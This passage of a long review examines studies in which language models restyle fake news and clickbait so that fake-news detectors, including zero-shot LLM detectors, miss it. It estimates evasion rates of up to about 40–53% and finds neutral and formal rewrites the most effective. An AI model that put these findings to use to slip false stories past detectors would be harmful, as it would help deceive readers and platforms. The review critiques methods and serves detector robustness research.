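| LLaMA2-13B, zero-shot | 63.2 → 33.2 | 53.5 → 25.8 | 71.0 → 32.6 |
| Range of losses, ten trained detectors | 8.7–15.3 | 2.6–5.9 | 13.1–31.8 |
| Range of losses, three zero-shot models | 20.7–29.9 | 9.1–27.8 | 11.4–38.3 |

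The 38-point loss is the largest of 39 results, so it overstates the usual damage to fake news detectors. LLaMA2-13B, an open model from Meta, had this loss on LUN. No trained detector lost more than 32 points, and on GossipCop none lost more than six.

Random guessing on a balanced test set gives a macro-F1 of about 50, and labelling every article the same way gives 33.3. Any score below 33.3 means the detector was wrong more often than right, as LLaMA2-13B was on GossipCop.

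Rewriting both real and fake articles makes this test harsher than a real attack, because the publisher of a false story can't rewrite other people's accurate articles. Suppose a detector catches 85 of 100 fake articles and wrongly flags 15 of 100 real ones, for a macro-F1 of 0.85. If an attacker restyles the fakes and the detector catches only 60, macro-F1 falls to 0.72. If the tester also restyles the real articles as tabloid stories and the detector flags 40 of them, macro-F1 falls to 0.60. In both cases 40 fakes get through, so the further drop from 0.72 to 0.60 comes from false alarms and does not measure evasion.

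Wu and colleagues give evidence of the size of this extra loss by repeating the test with The Sun, a British tabloid, in place of the National Enquirer, and with The New York Times in place of CNN. With the fakes still in CNN style, changing the tabloid raised RoBERTa's score on LUN from 52.5 to 68.3, and LLaMA2-13B's from 32.6 to 50.8. Changing CNN to The New York Times moved the same two scores by about one point or less. If the CNN-style fakes were the same texts throughout, each detector caught the same number of them with either tabloid. More than half of RoBERTa's 29.7-point loss on LUN, and nearly half of LLaMA2-13B's 38.3-point loss, therefore depended on which tabloid the real articles imitated. On GossipCop and PolitiFact, changing the tabloid changed RoBERTa's score by only about two points.

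Wu and colleagues attribute the heavy losses on LUN partly to the recognisable styles of satire, hoaxes and propaganda. A detector trained on these articles learns to rely on style, and the attack then reverses that cue. They add that LUN's training and test articles come from different publishers. This part of the explanation is doubtful, because they also write that they split LUN at random, which would normally put the same publishers in both sets. Losses were smaller on GossipCop, where the real articles are celebrity news too, so there was probably less difference in style for the attack to reverse. RoBERTa also started at only 74 there, so its score had less room to fall.

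The number of CNN versions that kept their false claims is unknown. Wu and colleagues checked a related set, the training articles they had rewritten in an objective tone for SheepDog, their own more robust detector. GPT-3.5 extracted the central claim from one version of an article and judged whether the other version supported it. It judged the claim supported in 86% to 89% of cases. In the example they print, the rewrite added "allegedly" to an accusation and changed "just a month ago" to "not long ago". If the CNN rewrites changed the claims as often, some articles that appeared to evade detection no longer made quite the same claim.

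### Plain paraphrasing

Das and Dodge (2025), in *Fake News Detection After LLM Laundering*, tested paraphrasing with no target style. They paraphrased with a GPT model, a Llama model and Pegasus, which is older and smaller. Their 17 detectors ranged from decision trees on word counts to fine-tuned BERT, T5 and Llama. One dataset contained 10,554 real and fake items about COVID-19. The other, LIAR, contained about 12,800 short statements by politicians, each given one of six labels from "true" to "pants-fire".

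On the COVID-19 data, every detector did slightly worse on every set of paraphrases. BERT's F1 fell from 0.930 to 0.922 on GPT's paraphrases, 0.902 on Llama's and 0.877 on Pegasus's. The largest loss was 6.8 points, for a convolutional network on Pegasus's paraphrases. No detector lost more than five points on GPT's.

Pegasus did the most damage to most detectors, but it was not necessarily the best attacker. By BERTScore, its COVID-19 paraphrases were much further from the originals in meaning than GPT's, with a standardised difference (Hedges' g) of 1.78, where 0.8 counts as large. BERTScore misses many small changes of meaning, as explained above, but a gap this large suggests that Pegasus often lost part of the content. Some of its apparent successes may therefore come from texts whose original label no longer applied.

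Paraphrasing had no consistent effect on F1 on the LIAR dataset. BERT's F1 rose from 0.232 on the originals to between 0.238 and 0.251 on the paraphrases, while a recurrent network's fell from 0.258 to between 0.192 and 0.247. These results can't show much about robustness because the detectors were weak even before rewriting. BERT was right 25% of the time on the originals, while always answering "half true" would be right about 21% of the time.

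A more basic problem with reading these results as attacks is that Das and Dodge do not state whether they trained each detector once, on the original texts, or again on each set of paraphrases. They write that they measured "the same set of detectors" on both kinds of text, which fits either procedure. They also consider whether paraphrasing could help as an extra step in a detection pipeline, and a developer who added such a step would probably retrain. A real attacker faces a detector trained before the attack. If Das and Dodge retrained theirs, the detectors had already learned from correctly labelled output of the same paraphraser, so a small loss would only mean that the paraphrases can still be classified. Wan and colleagues likewise found only slight changes in accuracy when they rewrote whole datasets and kept the ordinary split between training and test.

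The published scores don't show how many fakes passed, either. Das and Dodge paraphrased both real and fake items, and their recall scores equal accuracy in every row for the COVID-19 data. This happens when software averages recall over the classes, weighted by class size, which always gives the same number as accuracy rather than the share of fake items that the detector caught.

They propose that a shift in sentiment contributes to the errors. To investigate, they used LIME, which hides different words of a text and estimates how much each word contributed from the changes in the prediction. BERT had correctly classified as fake a COVID-19 post containing words such as "hoax" and "misinformation". Llama's rewrite instead referred to an "essential tip" and verifying accuracy, and BERT classified it as real. A sentiment classifier scored the original 0.58 for negative and 0.01 for positive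 sentiment, and the rewrite 0.08 and 0.21.

Das and Dodge measure the shift as

$$S=(P_h-N_h)-(P_l-N_l),$$

where $P$ and $N$ are the positive and negative scores, $h$ marks the human-written text and $l$ the language model's version. For this post, $S$ is −0.70. Such large shifts were rare. Among the GPT paraphrases of the COVID-19 data, about 6.9% had a shift of more than 0.5 in either direction, and 0.45% had one of more than 1. The paper does not compare the shifts of texts that fooled a detector with those of texts that didn't, so the explanation rests on a few examples. A later conference version, *The Role of Sentiment Shift*, is no firmer and refers to "a possible sentiment shift". *Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks* (2026) takes a more direct approach and changes sentiment on purpose.

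### Three commercial models against four detectors

Mehdiyev ran the test closest to what a publisher of false stories would do, rewriting only the fake articles, leaving the real ones unchanged and keeping the detectors fixed. The articles come from ISOT, a dataset of American political news from 2016 and 2017. Its fake articles come from hyperpartisan publishers. Its real ones carried Reuters datelines, which Mehdiyev removed so that the detectors could not use them to identify real articles.

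Mehdiyev asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to rewrite the same 1,000 fake articles in a different style while keeping the factual claim. Gemini refused to rewrite some of the most partisan ones. Three language models then judged whether each rewrite had kept the claim, and Mehdiyev used only the 906 articles for which all three rewrites passed. He tested every detector on the same 906 stories from each rewriter, so differences between rewriters can't come from one of them having easier articles.

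In the best-known result, DeBERTa's F1 fell from 0.985 to 0.738 on the Claude rewrites. Assuming no false alarms (a precision of 1), recall equals F1/(2 − F1), so it fell from 97.0% to 58.5%.

The test design makes it possible to do better than this assumption. Let $q$ be the share of real articles that the detector wrongly flags. With equal numbers of fake and real articles,

$$F_1=\frac{2R}{1+R+q},\qquad R=\frac{F_1(1+q)}{2-F_1}.$$

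The attack changed neither the real articles nor the detector, so $q$ is the same before and after it. Recall before the attack can't exceed 1, so an F1 of 0.985 limits $q$ to about 3%. Recall after the attack is therefore between 58.5% and 60.3%, with the upper figure corresponding to the 3% limit.

For the evasion rate, $q$ cancels out. If $F$ is the F1 before the attack and $F'$ the F1 after it,

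$$E=1-\frac{R'}{R}=1-\frac{F'(2-F)}{F(2-F')}.$$

The formula assumes that the few fakes the detector originally missed still pass. These are the evasion rates it gives for Mehdiyev's published scores:

| Detector | F1 before | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TF-IDF, logistic regression | 0.977 | 21% | 12% | 22% |
| TF-IDF, support vector machine | 0.996 | 11% | 4% | 8% |
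| RoBERTa-large | 0.987 | 15% | 11% | 23% |
| DeBERTa-v3-large | 0.985 | 17% | 40% | 22% |

A single generic rewrite request got between 4% and 40% of the previously caught fake articles past the detector. The support vector machine's worst F1 was still high, at 0.936, but its recall had fallen from at least 99% to about 88%, so it missed one in nine of the fakes it used to catch.

The rates may be somewhat too high, because two of the three judges were GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had also written many of the rewrites. The judges accepted at least 99% of each model's output. Human annotators in *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* accepted 82%, though they judged different texts by a different standard. If one in ten of the Claude rewrites that evaded DeBERTa no longer made the original claim, DeBERTa's rate would be 36% instead of 40%.

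The comparison between detectors is weaker than the comparison between rewriters. Each score comes from a single training run, and the scores of fine-tuned encoders can vary a lot between runs. Mehdiyev also doesn't make clear whether the 906 articles were excluded from the detectors' training data. If they weren't, the scores before the attack are too high. A word-count model could also classify a rewritten training article correctly from its names and topic words, which would make it look more robust than it would be on new stories.

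Mehdiyev concludes that a detector's size is a poor guide to its robustness, which fits the table. The paper's figures do not support the stronger claim that the largest detector's performance fell most, because they list DeBERTa-v3-large at 304 million parameters, fewer than RoBERTa-large's 355 million.

### Size and direction of the style shift

Mehdiyev also measured how each rewriter changed the articles. All three shortened sentences by 26% to 32%, used 22% to 29% fewer pronouns, cut exclamation marks by about half and used far fewer words expressing certainty, such as "definitely". GPT-4o made the articles 17% longer, while the other two barely changed their length. On a sentiment scale from −1 (negative) to 1 (positive), the originals averaged −0.10, Claude's versions −0.15, GPT-4o's −0.05 and Gemini's 0.02.

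To summarise the change in one number, Mehdiyev took 20 such features and calculated

$$\sigma=\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{20}\left(\frac{\mu'_i-\mu_i}{s_i}\right)^2},$$

where $\mu_i$ is the average of feature $i$ in the original fake articles, $\mu'_i$ its average in the rewrites and $s_i$ its standard deviation among the originals. Gemini moved the articles by 2.55, GPT-4o by 3.44 and Claude by 5.66. From this, Mehdiyev concludes that the size of a style shift doesn't predict how well it evades a detector, and that its direction does.

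The numbers support the first half. Claude made the largest change, yet it was the weakest attacker against three of the four detectors and by far the strongest against DeBERTa. Gemini made the smallest change and did well against three detectors. The size of the change clearly doesn't determine the outcome, though three rewriters are too few to rule out a loose relationship.

The overall distances are also an unreliable measure of the size of the changes. The originals contain about one quotation mark per 2,100 words and punctuation marks, or one for every four articles. That is suspiciously few for political news, and the software may have missed curly quotation marks. The rate rose about ninefold in Gemini's versions, 16-fold in GPT-4o's and 30-fold in Claude's, which ranks the models in the same order as their overall distances. A large part of Claude's distance of 5.66 could come from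 this feature alone.

The claim about direction remains untested. A test would need the average features of the real articles, which the paper doesn't report. With $m_F$, $m_R$ and $m'$ as the average feature vectors of the fake, real and rewritten articles, each feature scaled as above, the direction could be measured as

$$\cos\theta=\frac{(m'-m_F)\cdot(m_R-m_F)}{\lVert m'-m_F\rVert\,\lVert m_R-m_F\rVert}.$$

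A value of 1 would mean that the rewriter moved the fakes straight towards real news, and 0 that it moved them at right angles to that direction. This would give only one value per rewriter, so it couldn't explain why Claude is the weakest attacker against the support vector machine and the strongest against DeBERTa. To explain that, a tester would have to know which features each detector uses. This is easy with logistic regression, because the change in the score before it becomes a probability is exactly $\sum_w \beta_w(x'_w-x_w)$, so the tester can list the words that contribute most.

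Mehdiyev instead matches features to detectors after the fact, arguing that logistic regression fails against Gemini because it relies on sentiment, and that the support vector machine fails against GPT-4o because it relies on length and punctuation. But both detectors receive the same TF-IDF values. Logistic regression also did almost equally badly against GPT-4o and Gemini, with F1 scores of 0.857 and 0.856, and that difference of one or two articles out of 906 is too small to need explaining. It is safer to conclude, as Mehdiyev also does, that a tester should try several rewriters, since a test with GPT-4o alone would have put DeBERTa's evasion rate at 17% instead of 40%.

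### Zero-shot detectors that stay confident

A wrong verdict does less harm if the detector is unsure of it, because a platform can send uncertain cases to human moderators. Singh and colleagues tested whether low confidence still signals a wrong verdict after a style attack. They ran three open models (LLaMA-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B) zero-shot on the restyled articles of Wu and colleagues.

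A model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that it is right about 80% of the time when it gives its answer a probability of 80%. To measure this, the researchers sorted the verdicts into ten bins by confidence and calculated the expected calibration error,

$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{10}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of verdicts in bin $m$, $n$ is the total, and acc and conf are the accuracy and average confidence within the bin. Zero is perfect.

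On the original LUN articles, LLaMA-3-8B had an accuracy of 86.9% and was almost perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0.016. Averaged over the four attacked test sets, its accuracy fell to about 49% and its calibration error rose to about 0.34. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average confidence would be about 82%, although only about half its answers were right. Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, calibration error rose by 0.23 to 0.35.

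Singh and colleagues also traced how the model reaches its verdict. They used the logit lens, which converts the model's internal state after each processing layer into a provisional answer with a probability. In LLaMA-3-8B, which has 32 layers, an answer for the original articles emerged around layer 22. Confidence rose too high at first, then came back down in the last layers. For the restyled articles, accuracy in the later layers stayed near or below chance, while confidence remained high. These results show where in the network the failure appears but don't establish its cause.

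A platform therefore can't use such a model's confidence to decide which restyled articles need a human check. The experiment doesn't show that fakes in particular get through. On LUN, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy was about 37% when the real articles imitated the National Enquirer and about 59% when they imitated The Sun. Wu and colleagues found the same pattern. If the fakes were the same in both cases, the model flagged about 44 more of every 100 real articles in the Enquirer version, and it could have caught anywhere from about 18% to 74% of the restyled fakes. Singh and colleagues suggest that sensational rewrites make all articles sound fake. If that is right, many of the confident errors are false alarms on true stories.

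### Newer models, and models that check evidence

These open models are small, and a stronger model may depend less on style. *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?* tested four models current in early 2026, all zero-shot: GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2. On 1,421 real entertainment articles from GossipCop, GPT-5.2 wrongly labelled 20.9% as fake and DeepSeek 17.5%, compared with 1.5% for Claude and 1.0% for Gemini.

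Rewriting 50 of the real articles as harder news had no consistent effect. GPT-5.2 flagged 11 of the originals and 16 of the rewrites. Nine of its verdicts changed, seven of them from "real" to "fake". If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time, so the increase may be due to chance. Some verdicts also change without any rewriting. The researchers reran DeepSeek on the 249 real entertainment articles it had flagged, using the same prompt and a randomness setting of zero, and it cleared 94 of them.

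This test measures false alarms rather than evasion, because it rewrote no fake articles. Its closest result to evasion is DeepSeek's recall of 51.3% on 347 fake entertainment articles in their original wording, which means that DeepSeek missed about half of them without any rewriting. The paper doesn't report recall for the other three models, so Claude's and Gemini's low false-alarm rates could mean either that they classify articles accurately or that they rarely label anything fake.

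The detectors so far used only an article's text and what they had learned in training. A model that can compare a claim with evidence has less need to rely on tone. *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* tested this with 11 open models of 2 to 38 billion parameters, which had to decide whether a table or figure supported a scientific claim. A language model had reworded the claims, for instance to improve grammar, make them more convincing to reviewers or make them more cautious. Rewording lowered F1 by at most 3.4 points, and most changes were too small to distinguish from chance.

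Cautious wording still made all 11 models more likely to accept claims that the evidence refuted, by 2 to 9 percentage points. Part of that increase is reasonable, because "roughly 13%" is easier to support than "13%". A publisher could use cautious wording in a news story too, but the models were tested on scientific claims with the right evidence already attached. A fact-checking system for news would first have to find that evidence.

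### Why the studies disagree

| Study | Articles rewritten | Style requested | Detectors | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Fake and real | Reputable for fake, tabloid for real | Ten trained beforehand, three zero-shot | 3–38 points of macro-F1 |
| Das and Dodge, COVID-19 data | Fake and real | None | Trained, possibly again on paraphrases | 1–7 points of F1 |
| Mehdiyev | Fake only | Any different style | Trained beforehand | 2–25 points of F1 |
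| Singh and colleagues | Same texts as Wu and colleagues | Same | Zero-shot | 31–44% of original accuracy |

These losses are measured on different scales. Mehdiyev reports F1 for the fake class alone, while Wu and colleagues report macro-F1, which also includes the real class. F1 for the real class falls less when only the fake articles are rewritten. In macro-F1, DeBERTa's 24.7-point loss would be about 20 points.

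The dataset matters at least as much. In the same study, the same rewriter and prompt lowered RoBERTa's score by three points on GossipCop and 30 on LUN. A detector loses most when style separated the classes well in its training data and the rewrite reverses that cue. It loses little when style was a weak cue or its performance was already poor. Mehdiyev chose a dataset that pairs partisan sites with mainstream reporting, on which the detectors were almost perfect. Their performance had a lot of room to fall, and the evasion rates of 4% to 40% may not carry over to a platform whose real and fake articles look more alike.

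Wan and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison by keeping the datasets the same and varying only how rewriting lined up with the labels. In one version, they used three general prompts, such as a request to paraphrase, as the cue. When the match between prompt and label changed from training to test, BERT's average accuracy fell from 78.1% to 17.3%. Plain paraphrasing is therefore enough to cause a collapse if a detector has learned to associate it with a label. Llama 3 and Mistral, working zero-shot, had no such training and lost four points or less. But they did badly in the tests with CNN and the National Enquirer, probably because they had already learned to associate tabloid prose with falsehood from the text they were trained on.

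## Changing the tone: sentiment in news and style in clickbait headlines

Das and Dodge suspected that paraphrases fool detectors by shifting an article's sentiment, but they did not vary sentiment deliberately. Two studies from 2026 do change the tone, one by making news articles positive, negative or neutral, and the other by rewriting clickbait headlines in six styles. Both report large losses in detector performance, but neither study's figures can be read directly as an evasion rate.

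### Positive, negative and neutral news

*Robust Fake News Detection using Large Language Models under Adversarial Sentiment Attacks*, by Tahmasebi, Müller-Budack and Ewerth, uses a single prompt to instruct a language model to rewrite an article with positive, negative or neutral sentiment, without changing its facts or length. The test articles are the same PolitiFact and GossipCop articles that Wu and colleagues used.

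Earlier research had linked negative sentiment with fake news and positive sentiment with real news. Tahmasebi and colleagues therefore began by making the fakes positive and the real articles negative. These are the macro-F1 scores before and after:

| Detector | PolitiFact | GossipCop |
|---|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 81.3 → 59.8 | 74.1 → 58.0 |
| SheepDog (RoBERTa trained on restyled articles) | 89.9 → 78.4 | 77.1 → 70.6 |
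| LLaMA-3.1-8B, zero-shot | 72.7 → 67.7 | 54.4 → 50.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, zero-shot | 58.4 → 53.3 | 46.8 → 41.4 |

RoBERTa lost 16 points on GossipCop, compared with only three for the CNN and National Enquirer rewrites in the earlier study. The two results are only loosely comparable, because each study trained its own copy of RoBERTa and the copies already scored differently on the original PolitiFact articles (81.3 here, 87.4 in the earlier study). The zero-shot models lost less, but their scores on the original GossipCop articles were already close to chance.

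This attack again rewrites both classes, so its losses include both evasion and false alarms. The two can be separated for LLaMA because the researchers also rewrote the whole test set in each tone and counted every verdict that changed. The last column below shows the evasion rate before any check on the claims.

| Version | Real articles flagged | Fakes caught | Caught fakes that pass once rewritten |
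|---|---:|---:|---:|
| PolitiFact, original | 0 of 45 | 22 of 45 | |
| Positive | 12 | 25 | 4 of 22 (18%) |
| Negative | 13 | 30 | 2 of 22 (9%) |
| Neutral | 5 | 16 | 10 of 22 (45%) |
| GossipCop, original | 159 of 792 | 267 of 792 | |
| Positive | 401 | 438 | 26 of 267 (10%) |
| Negative | 431 | 505 | 34 of 267 (13%) |
| Neutral | 162 | 201 | 128 of 267 (48%) |

A positive or negative tone made LLaMA flag more articles as fake, both real and fake ones. The negative versions of GossipCop articles changed 632 of its 1,584 verdicts, but its macro-F1 fell only from 54.4 to 54.3, because the additional fake articles it caught made up for the additional real ones it wrongly flagged.

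In the first attack on GossipCop, LLaMA caught 438 of the positive versions of fake articles, compared with 267 of the originals, so making every false story positive would have got fewer of them past this model. Its four-point loss came entirely from negative real articles that it wrongly flagged.

Neutral rewriting worked much better for the attacker. Nearly half of the fakes that LLaMA had caught passed as real after it, with a 95% confidence interval of 42% to 54% on GossipCop and 27% to 65% on the much smaller PolitiFact set. All three versions of an article are machine-written, so machine-written prose alone can't explain the difference. Tahmasebi and colleagues suggest that models associate a neutral tone with truth because news agencies try to report neutrally while fake news appeals to emotion.

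Recall understates this effect. It fell only from 34% to 25% on GossipCop, because LLaMA detected the neutral versions of 62 fake articles whose originals it had missed. A real attacker would leave those originals unchanged, and LLaMA would then detect 139 of the 792 fake articles, or 18%.

The trained detectors did not share this weakness, at least on GossipCop. Qwen, like LLaMA, let neutral fakes through, catching only 10 of 45 on PolitiFact and 29 of 792 on GossipCop. SheepDog caught 96% of them on GossipCop and 98% on PolitiFact, where it had caught 88% in their original wording. But it also flagged 93% of the real GossipCop articles when they were rewritten neutrally, so its macro-F1 there was only 39.6 even though it missed few fakes. Machine-written prose can't be the only reason, because SheepDog still scored 70.6 on the positive and negative rewrites.

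The results for the ordinary fine-tuned encoder are harder to use. The study describes it as RoBERTa, but the table of results on neutral articles lists DeBERTa. On GossipCop it caught 87% of the neutral fakes but also flagged 45% of the real articles as fake. Its PolitiFact scores can't be right, because they show 100% precision for both classes but recall below 100% for both. With only two labels, every missed fake is labelled real, which lowers precision on real articles. The finding that neutral fakes are the hardest to catch therefore depends on the results for zero-shot models.

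An expert in misinformation compared 30 PolitiFact articles with their rewrites, ten in each tone, to check whether the rewrites kept the facts. All ten neutral versions did. The negative versions did worst, at seven out of ten, mostly because the language model had altered quotations to make them sound negative. The neutral result is encouraging, but with only ten articles the true rate could be as low as 72% (again by the Wilson method). The expert checked no GossipCop articles, but if 28% of the neutral GossipCop fakes that got past LLaMA no longer made their original claim, the evasion rate there would be about 35% instead of 48%.

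### Clickbait in six styles

Hasan and colleagues imagine an attacker who posts clickbait as comments under related social-media posts. To simulate this, they matched 15,999 clickbait headlines with similar posts from Reddit. Phi-3, a small language model from Microsoft, then produced rewrites in six styles. Hasan and colleagues ran two classifiers on the originals and the rewrites:

| Version | Caught by "RoBERTa" | Caught by BERT | Evasion, "RoBERTa" | Evasion, BERT |
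|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Original | 99.98% | 99.91% | | |
| Casual | 80.27% | 98.64% | 20% | 1% |
| Humorous | 76.00% | 97.47% | 24% | 2% |
| Clickbait | 73.70% | 97.70% | 26% | 2% |
| Neutral | 63.62% | 89.27% | 36% | 11% |
| Inspirational | 56.78% | 96.29% | 43% | 4% |
| Formal | 46.83% | 85.27% | 53% | 15% |

The evasion rates follow from the recall figures if every rewrite is still clickbait, which is doubtful for the neutral and formal ones. They differ from the misclassification rates of 2.58% to 30.63% in the study's abstract, which come from a separate comparison of texts with high and low curiosity scores.

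"RoBERTa" is in quotation marks because the model's identity is uncertain. The tables and discussion call it RoBERTa, but the methods section and the list of settings name DeBERTa-v3-base. The only RoBERTa model in the methods section is used to label emotions. A developer choosing between encoders can't tell from this study which one was so fragile.

Phi-3's "clickbait" rewrites serve as a control. If Phi-3 did as asked, they are still clickbait in tone, yet the "RoBERTa" classifier missed 26% of them. Much of its loss of recall therefore seems to come from the rewriting itself and not from a more sober tone. Formal rewrites lowered recall by 27 points more than clickbait rewrites did for "RoBERTa", and by 12 points more for BERT. Neutral rewrites also evaded both models more often than clickbait rewrites did. Inspirational rewrites seriously lowered recall only for "RoBERTa".

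The test set contains only clickbait, so it can't show how often a classifier wrongly flags ordinary headlines. A classifier that flagged every casual sentence would catch all of the casual rewrites and appear robust to them. BERT's high scores could come partly from such a tendency. Testing it on ordinary headlines restyled in the same six ways would show whether they do.

The scores on the original texts are suspiciously high. A recall of 99.98% means three misses in 15,999 headlines. Hasan and colleagues write that they trained on the full clickbait dataset and then used its clickbait texts for the attack, and they don't mention holding any of it out for testing. The classifiers had probably seen the test headlines, with their labels, during training.

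Easy data may be another reason. The study names the Clickbait Challenge 2017 as its source. The system with the best F1 in that competition found 65% of the clickbait in a hidden test set, with an accuracy of 85.6%, according to *The Clickbait Challenge 2017* (Potthast, Hagen and colleagues, 2018). But the figure of 15,999 matches the number of clickbait examples in a different collection, the 32,000 headlines used in *ClickGuard* (Chawla, Dhiman and colleagues, 2026), which come from outlets such as BuzzFeed, ScoopWhoop, The Guardian and Wikinews. Detectors can score nearly perfectly on such data even when tested on held-out examples. The ClickGuard detector reached 96.9% on a held-out fifth of its collection, and a fairly simple recurrent network reached an F1 of 0.994 on held-out examples from another set of clickbait and ordinary headlines, according to *How-to Present News on Social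 Media* (2020).

Both problems also affect the evasion rates, probably in opposite directions. If a headline was in the training data, the classifier may label its rewrite correctly because the names and topic are the same, which would make evasion look too rare. If most of the clickbait came from a few entertainment sites and the other headlines came from news organisations, formal prose would be a strong sign that a headline wasn't clickbait. Formal rewrites would then evade the classifier more often than on a feed where the same outlets publish both kinds of headline.

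It is also unknown how well the rewrites kept the original meaning, because the study's similarity scores, from 0.59 to 0.89, compare headlines with Reddit posts, not with their rewrites.

### A formula for curiosity

Hasan and colleagues also try to measure why some rewrites are harder to catch. They use the valence-arousal-dominance scale, which describes an emotion with three numbers. Valence ($V$) is how pleasant it is, arousal ($A$) how stirred up it makes a person, and dominance ($D$) how much in control the person feels. Fear, for example, has low valence, high arousal and low dominance. A ready-made model labels the emotion in each text, and the researchers convert the label into three values between 0 and 1. They then define the *curiosity gap* of a text $x$ as

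$$CG(x)=A_x(1-D_x)+V_x.$$

The product is large when a text excites readers but leaves them without a sense of control or closure, a combination the researchers call "activated uncertainty". They add valence because they expect pleasant content to attract clicks.

With invented values, a plain post ($A=0.3$, $D=0.6$, $V=0.5$) scores 0.62 and a teasing comment ($A=0.8$, $D=0.3$, $V=0.6$) scores 1.16, as intended. But a frightening cliffhanger ($A=0.9$, $D=0.2$, $V=0.1$) scores 0.82, less than the 0.98 for a cheerful headline that tells the whole story ($A=0.4$, $D=0.8$, $V=0.9$). The formula doesn't measure whether information is missing, so a headline that withholds nothing can still get a high "curiosity gap" score.

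The researchers measure the change from a post $p$ to a restyled comment $c$ as

$$\Delta CG=CG(p)-CG(c).$$

For the plain post and the teasing comment above, this gives 0.62 − 1.16 = −0.54. A comment that raises curiosity therefore gets a negative value, yet the study interprets large positive values as a sign of heightened curiosity.

The study's conclusion depends on the sign of $\Delta CG$. Among the texts with the highest values, "RoBERTa" caught 69.4% and BERT 94.7%. Among those with the lowest, they caught 72.7% and 97.4%. Hasan and colleagues conclude that stronger curiosity makes clickbait harder to detect. But if they used the formula as printed, the texts that were harder to detect are the ones that raise curiosity least relative to the post, which supports the opposite conclusion.

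Curiosity can explain little of the difference in recall between the two groups, because their mix of styles accounts for most of it. Neutral rewrites, which both classifiers often missed, made up 28.9% of the group with the highest values. The other group had more casual, humorous and inspirational rewrites, which together made up about a quarter of it. If each style had its average recall in both groups, the mix of styles alone would produce a difference of roughly two points for each classifier. The actual differences were 3.4 and 2.7 points.

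### When a rewrite stops being clickbait

A clickbait headline may no longer be clickbait once its tone changes, whereas a fake story is still fake. The example below shows how hard such cases are to judge. For the experiment in *Does Clickbait Actually Attract More Clicks?* (Molina et al., 2021), a former journalist turned a plain headline about Iran into seven clickbait versions. The example uses one of them, "Want to Know the Secret Behind Iran's Nuclear Deal?", and three invented versions.

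| Version | Withholds the main fact? | Excited or teasing tone? | If the classifier passes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Want to Know the Secret Behind Iran's Nuclear Deal? | Yes | Yes | Wrong |
| A confidential aspect of Iran's nuclear agreement | Yes | No | Depends on the definition |
| Confidential agreement permits Iran to expand its nuclear programme | No | No | Right |
| OUTRAGEOUS secret deal lets Iran expand its nuclear programme! | No | Yes | Depends on the definition |

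Mordecki and colleagues define clickbait as a headline that withholds information, so the last version doesn't qualify. Their annotators decided that a headline about a celebrity who called her boyfriend a thief wasn't clickbait because, although sensational, it left nothing out. The second version is borderline even under their rules, which require the missing information to make readers curious. A definition based on exaggeration would include the last version but not the second.

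A faithful rewrite of the question can easily produce the second version but not the third. A language model given only the headline would have to guess the secret. The Reddit posts in Hasan and colleagues' experiment would not reliably help, because they resemble the headlines but are not the articles behind them. If clickbait is defined by missing information, many of the neutral and formal rewrites may therefore still be clickbait that the classifiers wrongly passed.

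Hasan and colleagues define clickbait differently, as text with high emotional intensity relative to its information, and expect "de-clickbaited" rewrites to lower arousal or raise dominance. By this definition, a formal rewrite that removes the emotion would no longer be clickbait, even if it still withheld the fact. This is the strongest reason to doubt that all the misses in their table are errors.

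Labelling a headline by the instruction in the prompt doesn't guarantee a correct label either. Aperstein and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to turn neutral headlines into clickbait and labelled each result with the tactic they had requested. For a headline saying that the White House budget chief expected a delay in hitting the debt limit, they asked the model to withhold essential details. The model mainly replaced "expects" with "reveals" and called the delay "shocking". That made the headline more sensational but hardly less informative, so a human annotator might well disagree with its label.

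Only people who read the rewrites without knowing the classifier's verdicts can establish how many are still clickbait. Suppose they relabel 1,000 of the formal rewrites, of which "RoBERTa" passed 532 and flagged 468, and find that 400 are no longer clickbait. If 350 of those 400 had passed, only 182 of the 600 texts that are still clickbait evaded the classifier, which lowers the evasion rate from 53% to 30%. The other 50 are false alarms that the original test counted as correct detections. But if the 400 are split between passed and flagged texts in the same proportion as the full 1,000, the evasion rate stays at 53%. Relabelling would therefore show whether the classifier passed rewrites because they were no longer clickbait or merely because they were written formally.

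The result is only as reliable as the annotators' agreement. For the Clickbait Challenge, five crowd workers rated each tweet on a four-point scale from "not" to "heavily" clickbaiting. Their agreement was 0.21 on Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two annotators), and 0.36 when the organisers merged the scale into two labels. In *YTClickbait21K* (2026), a dataset of YouTube videos, pairs of annotators reached a kappa of 0.64 to 0.66.

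Mordecki and colleagues reached an agreement score of 0.825 by writing detailed rules and discussing their disagreements on a first sample of 100 texts. Under these rules, a headline may omit anything the publication's readers would already have known on the day it appeared, and a question isn't clickbait if the text itself answers it. Annotators need the date and outlet to apply such rules. *What Makes You CLIC* (2025), a study of Croatian headlines, showed annotators only the headline, as readers would see it, and found their judgements subjective.

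A tester should have people relabel the original headlines along with the rewrites, in random order. Some originals will turn out not to be clickbait under the chosen rules, and if people labelled only the rewrites, these changes in label would look like an effect of the rewriting.

Separate ratings for tone and for missing information would help too. In *Clickbait detection*, Kuntur and colleagues (2026) score each headline for "baitness" and "informativeness". "You Won't Believe What This Celebrity Did!" gets 0.82 for baitness and 0.18 for informativeness, while a headline reporting a 23% rise in solar adoption gets 0.21 and 0.79. A formal rewrite that still didn't say what the celebrity did should score low on both. These examples don't show whether that can happen, because the two scores add up to 1 in each, so one may just be 1 minus the other.

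### Smaller edits, and classifiers that disagree

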